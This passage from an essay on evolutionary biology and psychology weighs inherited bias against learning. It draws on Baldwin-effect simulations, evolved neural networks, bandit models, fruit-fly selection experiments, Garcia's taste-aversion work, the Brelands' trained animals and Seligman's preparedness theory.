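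The model suggests a different reason why pure instinct might be rare. As a behaviour gets closer to pure instinct, each further step brings a smaller benefit, so selection may be too weak to complete the process. Papineau makes a similar argument about the finches, which still go through a short period of trial and error when young. If almost any normal upbringing supplies the last bit of learning, genes that make that learning unnecessary bring hardly any advantage.

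The conclusion that the best strength is 0 or 1 also depends on how Turney's individuals decide. When its inherited guess and the lesson disagree, an individual with a strength of 0.7 follows the guess 70% of the time and the lesson 30% of the time, without weighing one against the other. It also gets only one lesson per case. Suppose instead that it gets three independent lessons, each right 80% of the time, and that its inherited guess is right 90% of the time. Always following the guess makes it right 90% of the time, and following the majority of the lessons makes it right 89.6% of the time. If it keeps its guess unless all three lessons contradict it, it is right 94.4% of the time. In this example, a bias that takes three lessons to overcome does better than either pure instinct or pure learning.

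A middle strength can also be best if one gene sets the strength for many cases. Suppose that noise is 5%, that 31 inherited guesses are right and one is wrong, and that all 32 share one strength. The chance of a perfect score is then 4.1% at strength 0 and 1.0% at strength 1, but 4.7% at a strength of about 0.4. Turney's model rules this out because each case has its own strength. Few real genomes could set a separate strength for every decision an animal makes.

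### Pure learning with nothing left to predict

Pure learning does well at low noise only because the lessons cover all 32 cases. If one lesson is missing, a pure learner must guess at random for that case, which halves its chance of a perfect score. With five lessons missing, the chance falls to 1/32 of what it was. What it learned about the other kinds of berry doesn't help, because the model treats each kind as unrelated to the rest. The pure learner is in the same position as Mitchell's learner without bias. An individual with an inherited guess could use it for the missing case, and even a very weak bias would determine the answer because no lesson would contradict it.

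Bias therefore has a different role here than in Mitchell's argument, because it makes an individual disregard data it already has. The simulation illustrates how inheritance can protect a learner from misleading data, but it involves no generalisation.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has a hidden bias of its own. Even an individual with twenty ?s, which may look like a blank slate, must be able to tell when it has succeeded, because it stops experimenting once it has closed all the switches. Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin.

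### How much the Baldwin effect explains

Hinton and Nowlan thought their result mattered only if evolution often faces problems in which partial solutions are worthless. Biologists who think most useful behaviours can evolve in small steps, each useful on its own, would have little need for the result. The simulation doesn't help settle how common such problems are in nature, because Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme case.

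*What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2020) reviews several doubts that later work has raised even about problems of this kind. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari found in 2015 that learning helps a population discover a useful trait. But once the trait has appeared and is valuable enough, it can spread just as fast among sexually reproducing individuals that cannot learn, although Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up the good combination. Other models suggest that learning slows its own final replacement by instinct, because selection has little to act on when everyone learns a trait reliably. The environment may even change before the replacement has got very far.

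Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, reran the 20-switch problem with a limit of 300 tries per individual. With learning, all 12 populations found the solution, usually in the first generation. Without learning, two did so within 200 generations. The average fitness of the populations without learning was 4.16, almost exactly what would result if those two reached nearly 20 and the other ten stayed at 1. Consistent with the finding of Santos and co-authors, the solution was hard to find without learning, but it seems to have spread once a population had it.

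Le mainly asked whether learning from others makes selection favour learning over instinct. Individuals could base their guesses on what successful members of the previous generation had done. In an environment that never changed, selection acted against ?s in all 132 runs, however much individuals copied. Copying made a ? much less of a disadvantage, so more of them survived, but it never made one an advantage. Selection began to favour ?s only when the correct settings changed from time to time. In further runs of 3,000 generations, every individual had a ? at 27.5% of the positions and no individual had one at the others. Drift produces this pattern, as in Harvey's simulation. Le concludes that learning that remains at the end of a simulation is no evidence that selection favoured it, and the same caution applies to Turney's middle strengths.

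Morgan and colleagues asked which parts of a behaviour become innate if the Baldwin effect operates. In their simulations, selection fixed the parts that were hardest to learn, that mattered most for fitness, or that other parts depended on. They then tested the effect of difficulty with human learners. In each of 40 generations, 60 people had 15 seconds to study which of eight cartoon amoebas were "good", and then sorted the amoebas from memory. Each person also had eight simulated genes. A "fixed" gene counted as a correct answer about one amoeba whatever the person said, and people with higher scores were more likely to pass their genes on to the next 60.

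When the rule depended only on colour or another single feature, people got 99% of the answers right by themselves, and fixed genes ended up at 28%, little more than the 25% that mutation alone would produce. When the rule combined three features and had exceptions, people got 85% right, and fixed genes reached 60% overall and 76% for the exceptions. The genes and their effects were artificial, but the differences in difficulty came from human learning. The result supports Turney's decision to give each case its own strength of bias, because fixed genes became common for the hard parts of a task while the easy parts were still left to learning.

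The process can also reverse. Morgan and colleagues ran simulations in which a trait was hard to learn while it was rare and easy once most of the population had it. Fixed genes spread at first and made the trait common. Learning it from others then became so reliable that the fixed genes were no longer much use, and most of them disappeared. The trait went from innate to learned without the population ever losing it.

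### Evolving networks that learn quickly

Unlike Turney's simulation, the one in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) evolved neural networks. Each network inherited starting weights and trained briefly on a task, and its performance after training determined its fitness. Its offspring inherited those starting weights with small random changes, but none of what it had learned.

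The main task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, with 100 passes through the training data in each lifetime, the networks did not improve at it. Midler and Vazquez then trained networks from different generations until they exceeded 99% accuracy. Networks with no evolutionary history took 1,597 passes on average, while those from the last generation took 148.

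Turney's model leaves out this kind of bias. In that model, an individual inherits answers, and a stronger bias reduces the effect of learning. The evolved networks had not inherited usable answers and still depended on training, but their inheritance let them learn much more from the same lessons.

The journal eLife published the work as a preprint with public reviews and called it useful but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer doubted that animals could inherit anything as detailed as a full set of weights, and noted that the networks evolved on a single task, whereas real evolution prepares a brain for many. Another noted that Hinton and Nowlan's individuals already inherited a starting point without inheriting what their parents had learned, and that the method closely resembles existing ones, including one from the 2018 paper *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*. The same reviewer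 suspected that evolution had merely pushed the network's internal responses to different items further apart, which would make any later sorting easier.

The first reviewer also asked how much of the improvement was due to selection. The question is reasonable because the random changes alone could have had a large effect. Each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Over 4,000 generations without selection, the noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 0.63$, while the original weights all lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks with very small starting weights often learn slowly at first, so larger weights might account for some of the speed-up. Repeating the experiment with parents picked at random would show how much of the speed-up occurs without selection.

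## When learning pays and when fixed behaviour pays

Turney's simulation doesn't show when a middle position is best, because mutation and drift, not selection, kept the strengths there. Slightly earlier theoretical work by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens is more helpful. A learner needs some things to stay the same, or what it learned yesterday will be no use today, so the common explanation that animals learn because their environments change is incomplete. In 1991 Stephens divided change into two questions: how stable the environment is from one generation to the next, and how reliable an individual's experience is within its lifetime.

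Suppose a bird eats red and black berries, and only one colour is safe at a time. The bird could inherit a taste for black berries, which are safe in a fraction $f$ of generations, or it could eat whichever colour was safe yesterday, which is the right choice on a fraction $r$ of days. As in Turney's model, the bird should use whichever method is right more often, so if learning has no drawbacks, it should learn when $r$ is greater than $f$. If $r$ is 90%, the inherited taste is better when $f$ is 95%, but learning is much better when $f$ is 50%. The inherited taste is also better when $f$ is 60% and $r$ is 55%, even though the safe colour changes often. Learning is therefore most useful when the safe colour changes often between generations but rarely within a lifetime.

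The value of learning is therefore how much better a learner does than an animal with a fixed rule. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) models animals that search for food in patches. Some use their experience of earlier patches to decide when to leave the next one, and others follow a genetically fixed rule. The conditions in which the learners did best were partly different from those in which they had the largest advantage over the fixed-rule animals.

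If neither inheritance nor experience is a much better guide than chance, an animal's behaviour might also change at random. According to the model in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, this can benefit a population when selection pressures fluctuate over roughly a lifetime. Such behaviour is hard to place on Turney's scale, because it changes during an animal's life but not in response to experience.

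### Combining inheritance and experience

The bird with the two colours has to follow one source or the other, as Turney's individuals do. An animal that estimates a quantity can combine them. Suppose the bird needs to judge how much food a bush holds. The true amount varies between environments with variance $t^2$, and the bird inherits the average as its starting estimate. It then makes $n$ independent observations, each with noise variance $s^2$. If it gives weight $w$ to the inherited estimate and $1-w$ to the average of its observations, its expected squared error is

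$$w^2t^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + t^2}$$

The table gives the best weight, and the resulting error, for $t = 1$ and $s = 2$.

| Observations | Best weight on the inherited estimate | Error with inheritance only | Error with observations only | Error with the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
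| 16 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.038 |

The best weight lies between 0 and 1 unless the environment never varies or the observations contain no noise, so selection here favours a middle position. It does so more strongly when the two sources are more evenly matched. After four observations, combining them halves the error. After 100, the combination is only 4% better than the observations alone, and that gain could be outweighed if maintaining the inherited estimate reduced fitness even slightly.

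The same bird also moves along Turney's scale as it gets older. Its inherited estimate always counts for as much as four observations ($s^2/t^2 = 4$), so the bias keeps the same strength, measured by the evidence needed to overcome it. But as the bird makes more observations, the estimate's share in its judgement falls from 80% to 4%. If "instinct" means that inheritance outweighs data, one inherited mechanism can produce instinct in a young bird and learning in an old one.

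### When learning has a price

The bird gets its observations for free. Learning often has a price, and that can make an extreme best.

Suppose an animal faces the same two-way choice 100 times in its life. A learner chooses at random for the first 20 trials and is right every time after that, so it averages $10 + 80 = 90$ correct choices. An animal with a fixed response makes 100 correct choices if the response suits its environment and none if it doesn't. The fixed response does better on average if it suits more than 90% of environments. In a life of 40 trials, the learner averages 30 correct choices, so the fixed response needs to suit more than 75% of environments. In a life of 1,000 trials, it needs to suit more than 99%.

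These figures are based on a loss of one point per mistake. If each mistake had a 10% chance of killing the animal, only about 35% of learners would survive the ten mistakes they make on average. Turney gives self-defence as an example, since an animal is easier to kill before it has learned to defend itself well.

The example also assumes that the learner guesses at random while it learns. An animal could instead follow an inherited response during the first 20 trials and still learn from the results. If that response is right in 90% of environments, the animal would average $18 + 80 = 98$, while pure learning and pure instinct would both average 90. Whether an extreme is best therefore depends partly on whether an animal can learn while acting on instinct. A bird that instinctively eats black berries soon finds out if they make it ill, but one that instinctively avoids red berries never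 finds out that they have become safe.

### Learning not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a problem of the second kind, in which playing safe gives no information. They used a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The safe lever always pays 0. The risky lever pays a random amount with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_l$. The larger $\sigma_l$ is, the longer it takes to find out whether the risky lever is worth pulling. $\mu$ stays the same for one lifetime of $T$ pulls but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of $-1$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, so the safe lever is usually better, but not always.

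The player pulls the risky lever $n$ times at the start of its life, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$ of what the lever pays on average, and then stays with the lever that looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^{\star} = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\Big]$$

where "arg max" means the value of $n$ that makes the bracket largest. The first term is the cost of exploring, which averages 1 per pull. The second is what the player expects to earn from its remaining $T-n$ pulls, which pay $\mu$ each on average if it chooses the risky lever and nothing if it doesn't.

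The player calculates $\hat\mu$ with the same weighting formula as the bird, using $-1$ as the inherited estimate. The estimate therefore combines inheritance and experience, but the player's best behaviour changes abruptly. The table applies the formula to a life of 100 pulls with $\sigma_p = 1$.

| Noise per pull ($\sigma_l$) | Best number of exploratory pulls | Expected gain over always playing safe |
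|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

As the noise increases, the player should at first explore more, to make up for poorer information, and then suddenly not at all. The gain from exploring shrinks smoothly to nothing, so the threshold is sharp in behaviour but not in fitness. (The exact threshold depends on the player fixing $n$ in advance. If it could stop as soon as the first results looked bad, exploring would still pay at somewhat higher noise.)

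At a noise level of 1.6, the player should ignore the risky lever for life, even though that lever is better in about 16% of lifetimes and would earn roughly 50 points more in each. Life is too short for the player to recover the points lost in finding out whether the lever is better. A longer life can change this. Without any noise, a single exploratory pull is worthwhile if the player lives for at least 14 pulls. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the risky lever is better in only about 2% of lifetimes, and a life has to last at least 237 pulls for exploration to be worthwhile.

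Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code some behaviours because they always work and others because they are "too complex to be learned within a reasonable time frame". In the second case, the player hard-codes the safe choice and never acquires the knowledge it had no time to learn. Evolution could supply that knowledge only if the right answer were much the same in every generation, which is the ordinary reason for having an instinct.

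### A thousand networks near the threshold

Lange and Sprekeler also trained small neural networks on the same problem. Training over 30,000 simulated lifetimes adjusted each network's weights, which roughly corresponds to evolution. Within a lifetime the weights stayed fixed, and the network could learn only through its internal activity, which carried information from one pull to the next. The researchers then measured how often each network tried the risky lever when it was the worse one. The networks explored, or kept to the safe lever for life, in roughly the conditions the formula predicts, and networks with longer lives explored under a wider range of conditions.

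The researchers trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points in conditions close to the threshold, where learning was slightly better than fixed behaviour. The networks split into two groups. Networks in one group never pulled the risky lever, while those in the other explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the threshold, all 1,000 behaved similarly.

This result partly supports Turney's suggestion that evolution can turn a learned behaviour into an instinct by strengthening the bias of an existing circuit. The networks all had the same architecture, so one kind of circuit can support either strategy. But there may be no gradual route between the two. At a noise level of 1.6, a player that never explores scores 0, one that explores once loses 0.4 on average, and one that explores twice loses 0.1. Exploring once does worst because a single pull takes 1 off the score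 and gives too little information. If a population reduced its exploration one pull at a time, its average score would therefore fall before it rose. A mutation that stopped exploration in one step would avoid this drop.

In a second task, networks moved through a small grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of 11. The medium and large rewards kept their places during a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. Networks trained for short lives went to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained for longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lives went on to look for the large one. Exploring was worthwhile for one reward and not for another, so behaviour could combine learned and fixed parts.

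The more a network's lifetime in a test differed from the one it had trained for, the worse it did. For example, a network trained for a short life kept collecting the small reward even when it had time to look for a better one. Training had fixed how much each network explored, and that amount was right only for the lifetime it had trained for.

### Selection experiments on fruit flies

Biologists can test some of this theory on fruit flies, because a generation can take as little as two weeks. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes a procedure based on where females lay their eggs. The flies first encounter two surfaces, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. One also contains quinine, which flies find bitter but can't smell. Three hours later the flies get fresh surfaces without quinine. Those that remember which fruit was bitter lay their eggs on the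 other.

The learning score is the share of eggs on orange among flies that had bitter pineapple, minus the share on orange among flies that had bitter orange. If the shares are 70% and 40%, the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect learning, and 0 means the flies learned nothing.

Mery and Kawecki selected flies for learning by breeding each generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They also switched the good fruit between generations, so an inherited preference for either fruit was useless. In Stephens's terms, stability was low and reliability was high. The original flies showed no learning in this test, but all the selected populations did within two dozen generations.

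That experiment covers only the conditions most favourable to learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, varied both of Stephens's quantities. In a procedure like this, researchers can control stability by changing how often the same surface is the good one in successive generations, and reliability by changing how often the surface that was bitter in training is also the wrong place to lay eggs afterwards.

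The selection lasted 30 generations. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation that includes the work, reports that the interaction of the two quantities determined whether learning evolved. *Associative Learning in Insects*, by Hollis and Guillette, summarises the result in the same terms as the example of the bird with the two colours: flies evolved to learn only where experience was a better guide than a fixed choice, so a changing environment alone was not enough.

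Dunlap and Stephens published a second experiment in 2014. The two egg-laying sites differed in both smell and colour, as the blog post *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) explains. Some populations could rely on smell to tell which site to avoid, some on colour, some on both and some on neither. Dunlap-Lehtilä reports that after 40 generations, flies from populations in which only smell had been reliable learned better about smell than about colour, and the reverse was true where only colour had been reliable. Selection had therefore changed what the flies learned about most easily, as well as how much they learned.

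This seems to conflict with the finding that the flies Mery and Kawecki had selected also became better at associating a smell with a mechanical shock. The flies' ancestors had only had to associate fruit with a bitter taste, and Kawecki concludes that selection had improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. But the taste and shock tests both used smells, so the improvement could cover both bitter tastes and shocks and still be limited to smells. In that case, the two results are compatible.

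These experiments are good evidence that selection can favour learning in some changing environments and not in others, but they are less informative about the middle of the scale. To test the weighting formula, researchers would also have to vary how many lessons each fly gets and measure how far those lessons outweigh an inherited preference. They can no longer use the same flies, because the laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

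The results are also hard to apply to wild animals. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that "change" has different meanings in different models. Comparisons between living species don't settle the matter either, because they depend on assumptions about past environments that researchers often cannot check.

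### Why flies are not better learners already

Laboratory selection improved learning in flies so quickly that ordinary populations evidently already have the genetic variation for it. Kawecki suggests that the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits in nature. The flies selected for learning had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well for food. Conversely, populations selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse at learning.

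Unlike the 20 wasted trials in the earlier example, the shorter life that comes with a better brain harms an animal even if it never faces the problem that the brain is good for. In the rule for the two colours, the advantage of learning over a fixed response would then have to be greater than this loss. The loss is also shared between behaviours. If a fly already needs to learn about food, using the same ability to choose egg-laying sites may add very little to the loss.

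Hollis and Guillette raise a more basic objection to models of when learning evolves. If some conditions favour fixed behaviour, at least a few insects should have lost the ability to learn or never acquired it. Yet learning by association seems to be universal in insects. Hollis and Guillette had even found it in antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and so seemed very unlikely to learn. They argue that any nervous system can learn by association, and that the models describe when selection overrides this ability for a particular behaviour rather than when learning evolves.

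"Universal" goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because their survey lists several insect orders, including termites, mayflies and earwigs, in which they found no studies of learning. But failing to find learning is weak evidence that it is absent. The unselected flies in Kawecki's laboratory appeared not to learn in the standard test, but with enough extra training they scored about as well as the selected flies.

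## Inherited bias in what animals learn

Even if every nervous system can form associations, as Hollis and Guillette suggest, some associations may be easier to form than others. Until the 1960s, most learning theorists assumed that animals had almost no bias about what goes with what, and could link any cue they noticed to any outcome equally easily. They therefore expected laws worked out on rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys to hold for every species.

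### Taste, light, sickness and shock

The best-known evidence against this assumption came from radiation research. The psychologist John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation that had little visible effect on rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts that the chamber had plastic water bottles while the home cages had glass ones, so the rats might have been avoiding a slightly different taste. When Garcia gave them saccharin-flavoured water in the chamber, they drank far less of it.

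Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which cues rats would connect with which outcomes. Every lick at a spout gave the rat saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. Some rats afterwards became ill from radiation or a lithium injection, and others got an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

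This crossover rules out the simplest explanations. If tastes were simply easier to notice, both groups would have avoided the taste more than the other cue. If illness were simply the harsher punishment, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the other group did. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, and that a second experiment, with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues, had the same result.

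But neither experiment had a control group. In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out that illness might make a rat temporarily wary of any new taste, and that shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, regardless of what the rat had learned. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but don't last. Shocked rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after the shock but not five minutes later. Ill rats avoided a new taste 35 minutes after the injection but not six hours later.

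Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. In a single trial, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then got either lithium, which made it ill, or a shock. The next day it got the other punishment. All the rats had therefore been both ill and shocked, and they differed only in which cue they had met and which punishment had followed it. Four days later, the rats that had experienced light then shock, or saccharin then illness, almost completely stopped drinking when the spout produced that cue. The rats with the other two combinations showed no sign of having learned anything.

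An adult rat could have learned from its many earlier meals that tastes go with feelings in the gut. To reduce this possibility, Gemberling and Domjan repeated the experiment in 1982 with one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. After illness the pups avoided only the taste, and after shock they avoided only the cardboard. Experience before birth remains a possible explanation, since it can affect later behavior in other animals. For example, calls that ducklings hear before hatching affect how they later respond to their mother.

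Adult rats can learn to avoid a taste even when the illness follows hours later, but the pups learned only if the injection came immediately. A delay of 30 minutes was too long. So an animal can have the tendency to link taste with illness without the ability to link them across a long gap, although both usually count as the same specialised kind of learning.

Domjan counts about 3,000 published reports of learned taste aversions but fewer than a dozen papers that compare both kinds of cue with both kinds of outcome. The controlled evidence is good but depends heavily on one laboratory, since five of those papers came from Domjan's own group.

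### Trained animals that drifted

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and some of the animals had misbehaved in similar ways.

One act required a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food after every four or five coins. Pigs learned this quickly, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon that had learned to drop one coin into a box could not manage two, and spent minutes rubbing them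 together and dipping them into the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

Each of these mistakes looks like something the species does with food. Pigs root for it, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". It is a problem for the theory they started from, in which animals repeat whatever brings a reward. The pigs came to root the coin instead of carrying it straight to the bank, even though carrying it brought food sooner and took less effort.

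These are case reports by trainers, who picked a few failures from a larger number and had no comparison groups. Learning could also explain part of the drift. After many rewards, a coin signals food, and the pig may start to treat the coin as it would treat food. Pigeons similarly peck a key that lights up before grain arrives, although pecking doesn't bring the grain. On this explanation, the pig inherits a way of handling things that signal food, but learns through training that a coin is one of them. This would also explain why the trouble began after weeks of success.

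In the earlier example of the bird judging how much food a bush holds, inheritance mattered less as the bird gained experience. In the pigs, however, more experience brought out more of the inherited behaviour.

### Seligman's scale and Turney's

In 1966 the psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with sauce béarnaise and became violently ill about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him afterwards, even though he learned that stomach flu was going round and knew the sauce was not to blame. Seligman (1980) reports in *This Week's Citation Classic* that it still tasted foul 13 years later. The steak and the white plates did not become unpleasant to him.

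Garcia's results appeared within weeks, and in 1970 Seligman used them in a review that proposed a scale of "preparedness". Animals are prepared to make some associations, unprepared for others and contraprepared for a third group, which they learn with great difficulty or not at all. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that an association's place on the scale depends on how much training the animal needs to learn it. The abstract of the review's Spanish translation, *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, gives examples. Rats are prepared to associate tastes with illness and contraprepared to associate them with shock. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs will not yawn for food.

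Seligman's scale resembles Turney's, and the two seem to meet where learning becomes very fast. *Biological Constraints on Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes prepared behaviours as so easy to learn that they almost appear instinctive. But Seligman measures how much training an association takes, while Turney measures how far inheritance outweighs data. A small calculation shows that the two measures can rank cases differently. Suppose an animal starts with certain odds that a cue and an outcome go together, each pairing doubles those odds, and the animal reacts to the cue once the odds reach 8 to 1.

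| Starting odds | Pairings needed | Place on Seligman's scale | Bias strength (doublings away from even odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 in favour | 0 | Past the prepared end, since no learning is needed | 4 |
| 4 to 1 in favour | 1 | Prepared | 2 |
| Even | 3 | Unprepared | 0 |
| 1,024 to 1 against | 13 | Contraprepared | 10 |

Seligman's measure rises steadily from the top row to the bottom. Turney's falls to zero in the third row and is highest in the fourth, because it includes biases against an association as well as biases toward one. Seligman combines the strength and direction of a bias in a single number, while Turney separates them. A rat that needs a hundred shocks to start avoiding a taste is therefore at the far end of Seligman's scale from instinct, but close to instinct on Turney's because the data hardly affect it.

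A case's position on Turney's scale also depends on what the animal is deciding. A rat normally drinks saccharin readily, but one bout of illness is enough to stop it, so its inherited bias about saccharin is weak. Its inherited bias about whether a taste or a flash of light caused the illness is very strong. Seligman's measure combines both decisions because it counts only how soon the rat stops drinking. The pigs don't fit well on either scale. They quickly learned to carry coins, which should make the task a prepared one, but inherited behaviour still displaced what they had learned.

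Seligman also speculated that the laws and mechanisms of learning might change along the scale. Turney argues that evolution can turn learning into instinct by strengthening the bias of one circuit, which requires the mechanism to stay the same. Either view is compatible with a smooth ranking of associations by how hard they are to learn.

Counting pairings is also ambiguous in another way. If a cue attracts so much attention that each pairing quadruples the odds, an animal that starts at even odds needs two pairings instead of three. It looks more prepared, although it inherited no expectation about what the cue goes with. Much of the later argument about fear concerns whether animals inherit an expectation that snakes are dangerous or only pay more attention to them.

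### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Seligman applied preparedness to human phobias in 1971. People often develop intense fears of snakes, spiders and heights, but rarely of electric sockets, which are more dangerous to most of them. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, cite three studies, of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland. Raters judged how dangerous the object of each phobia would have been to people before modern technology, and gave most phobias 4 or 5 out of 5. A fourth group of researchers used a different method and reached somewhat different conclusions.

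Such figures can't separate inheritance from upbringing, because everybody has heard frightening things about snakes. Cook and Mineka avoided this problem in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989) by using laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Earlier work had shown that such monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching another monkey react fearfully to one. To find out whether they would learn to fear flowers in the same way, the researchers edited videotape so that a monkey appeared equally terrified of both.

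The films showed a monkey that could get a treat by reaching over an object in an open box. In one version the object was a toy snake, and the monkey refused to reach and showed other signs of fear for a minute. In the other version, editors replaced the snake with artificial flowers and kept the monkey's behaviour the same. Both versions also showed the monkey reaching calmly over wooden blocks. Twenty-two monkeys watched one version or the other over 12 sessions. Each session had two tapes with six minutes of fear on each, so each monkey in the flower group saw a total of 144 minutes of apparent fear of flowers.

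The monkeys that watched the snake films became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower films did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the difference was not just between animals and plants.

The result shows that equal evidence of danger had unequal effects on monkeys with no previous experience of either object. The monkeys might still be able to learn to fear flowers. Ohman and Mineka expect that people and animals can learn to fear arbitrary things, but that these fears form more slowly or fade sooner. In Rendell's terms, the bias would then be preferential rather than exclusive.

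### Attention or association

In *Sinking In* (2020), Heyes, Chater and Dwyer argue that psychologists drew the wrong conclusion from this line of work. They divide the mind into a periphery, which covers perception, movement, attention and motivation, and a centre, where memory and inference link one thing to another. In their view, evolution has specialised the periphery, which they compare to a scanner and a printer, but the centre learns about snakes, tastes and everything else in the same way.

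On taste, they argue first that rats can learn the combinations that were supposed to be so difficult. Rats do learn to avoid a flavour that comes before a shock if the gap between the two is longer than in Garcia's experiment. They also learn about lights, sounds and places that come before illness, as researchers find when they measure whether the rat stops moving or keeps away from the place, as well as how much it drinks. The second argument is that the difference is in the rats' behaviour. A rat that expects nausea makes faces of disgust, and one that expects pain freezes. In recent experiments by Dwyer and others, rats reacted in these two ways to both flavours and places, depending on whether nausea or pain had followed. The rats also cut their drinking of a flavour equally quickly whether it was followed by nausea or pain.

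This is good evidence that rats have specialised reactions to nausea and pain, but weaker evidence against a specialised link between taste and illness. The pain in those experiments came from an injection of strong salt solution, which hurts inside the body, while Garcia's rats had shocks to the feet. Both sets of results would occur if rats readily connect tastes with anything that happens inside the body, and lights and sounds with anything that happens to the skin.

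Heyes and colleagues do not cite the controlled experiments from Domjan's laboratory that bear directly on the claim about behaviour, although Domjan had reviewed them five years earlier. Miller found in 1984 that rats made ill after a taste avoided the place where the spout had been, while rats made ill after a light did not. Shocked rats again showed the reverse. When Miller delivered the taste through a tube in the mouth and played a noise regardless of what the rats did, the rats showed the same selectivity in freezing, gaping and other movements. These results conflict with reports that rats do learn to connect lights with illness when the measure is movement or place. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers who found such learning in 1978 had varied the delay before the illness.

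Flies that have evolved to learn better about smell or colour could simply be paying more attention to it. To test this, Heyes and colleagues propose breeding flies in a world where colour predicts bitterness and flavour predicts temperature. If the flies evolved to learn better about colour only when bitterness followed, and about flavour only when a change of temperature followed, attention could not explain the result, because paying more attention to colour should help with both outcomes. Miller and Domjan's rats already show a crossover of this kind, though among living rats rather than over generations of selection, and this also counts against an explanation based only on attention.

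These experiments suggest that rats learn to associate some cues and outcomes more readily than others. They can associate a taste with illness after one pairing, but need more favourable conditions to associate a taste with shock. "Contraprepared" was therefore probably too strong a word for taste and shock. Heyes and colleagues argue that the evidence for a central specialisation is no longer convincing, but don't claim to have shown that none exists.

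Critics of preparedness have a much stronger case about human fear. If people had a special mechanism for learning to fear snakes, they should learn that fear faster than other fears, keep it longer once the shocks stop, and hold on to it even when told that no more shocks are coming. Experiments have rarely found faster learning, and telling people that the shocks are over does change the fear. The main support for preparedness was that the fear fades more slowly, but a systematic review in 2018 found that most of the positive results came from one laboratory and that a large majority of the studies found no difference.

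An experiment by Lovibond and others in 1993 shows how attention can look like prepared learning. Participants first saw pictures one at a time, some of which came with a shock. Then they saw pairs of pictures, either a snake with a harmless object such as a mushroom, or two harmless objects such as a mountain and a flower. One picture in each pair had previously come with shocks. Participants reacted more strongly to the pairs with a snake, regardless of whether the snake or the harmless object had come with shocks. The snake strengthened the reaction even though participants had not learned to link it more strongly to the shock. Infants of six to nine months also seem to attend to snakes before they fear them. Their hearts slow more when they watch films of snakes than of elephants, which is a sign of attention, whereas fear would speed up their hearts.

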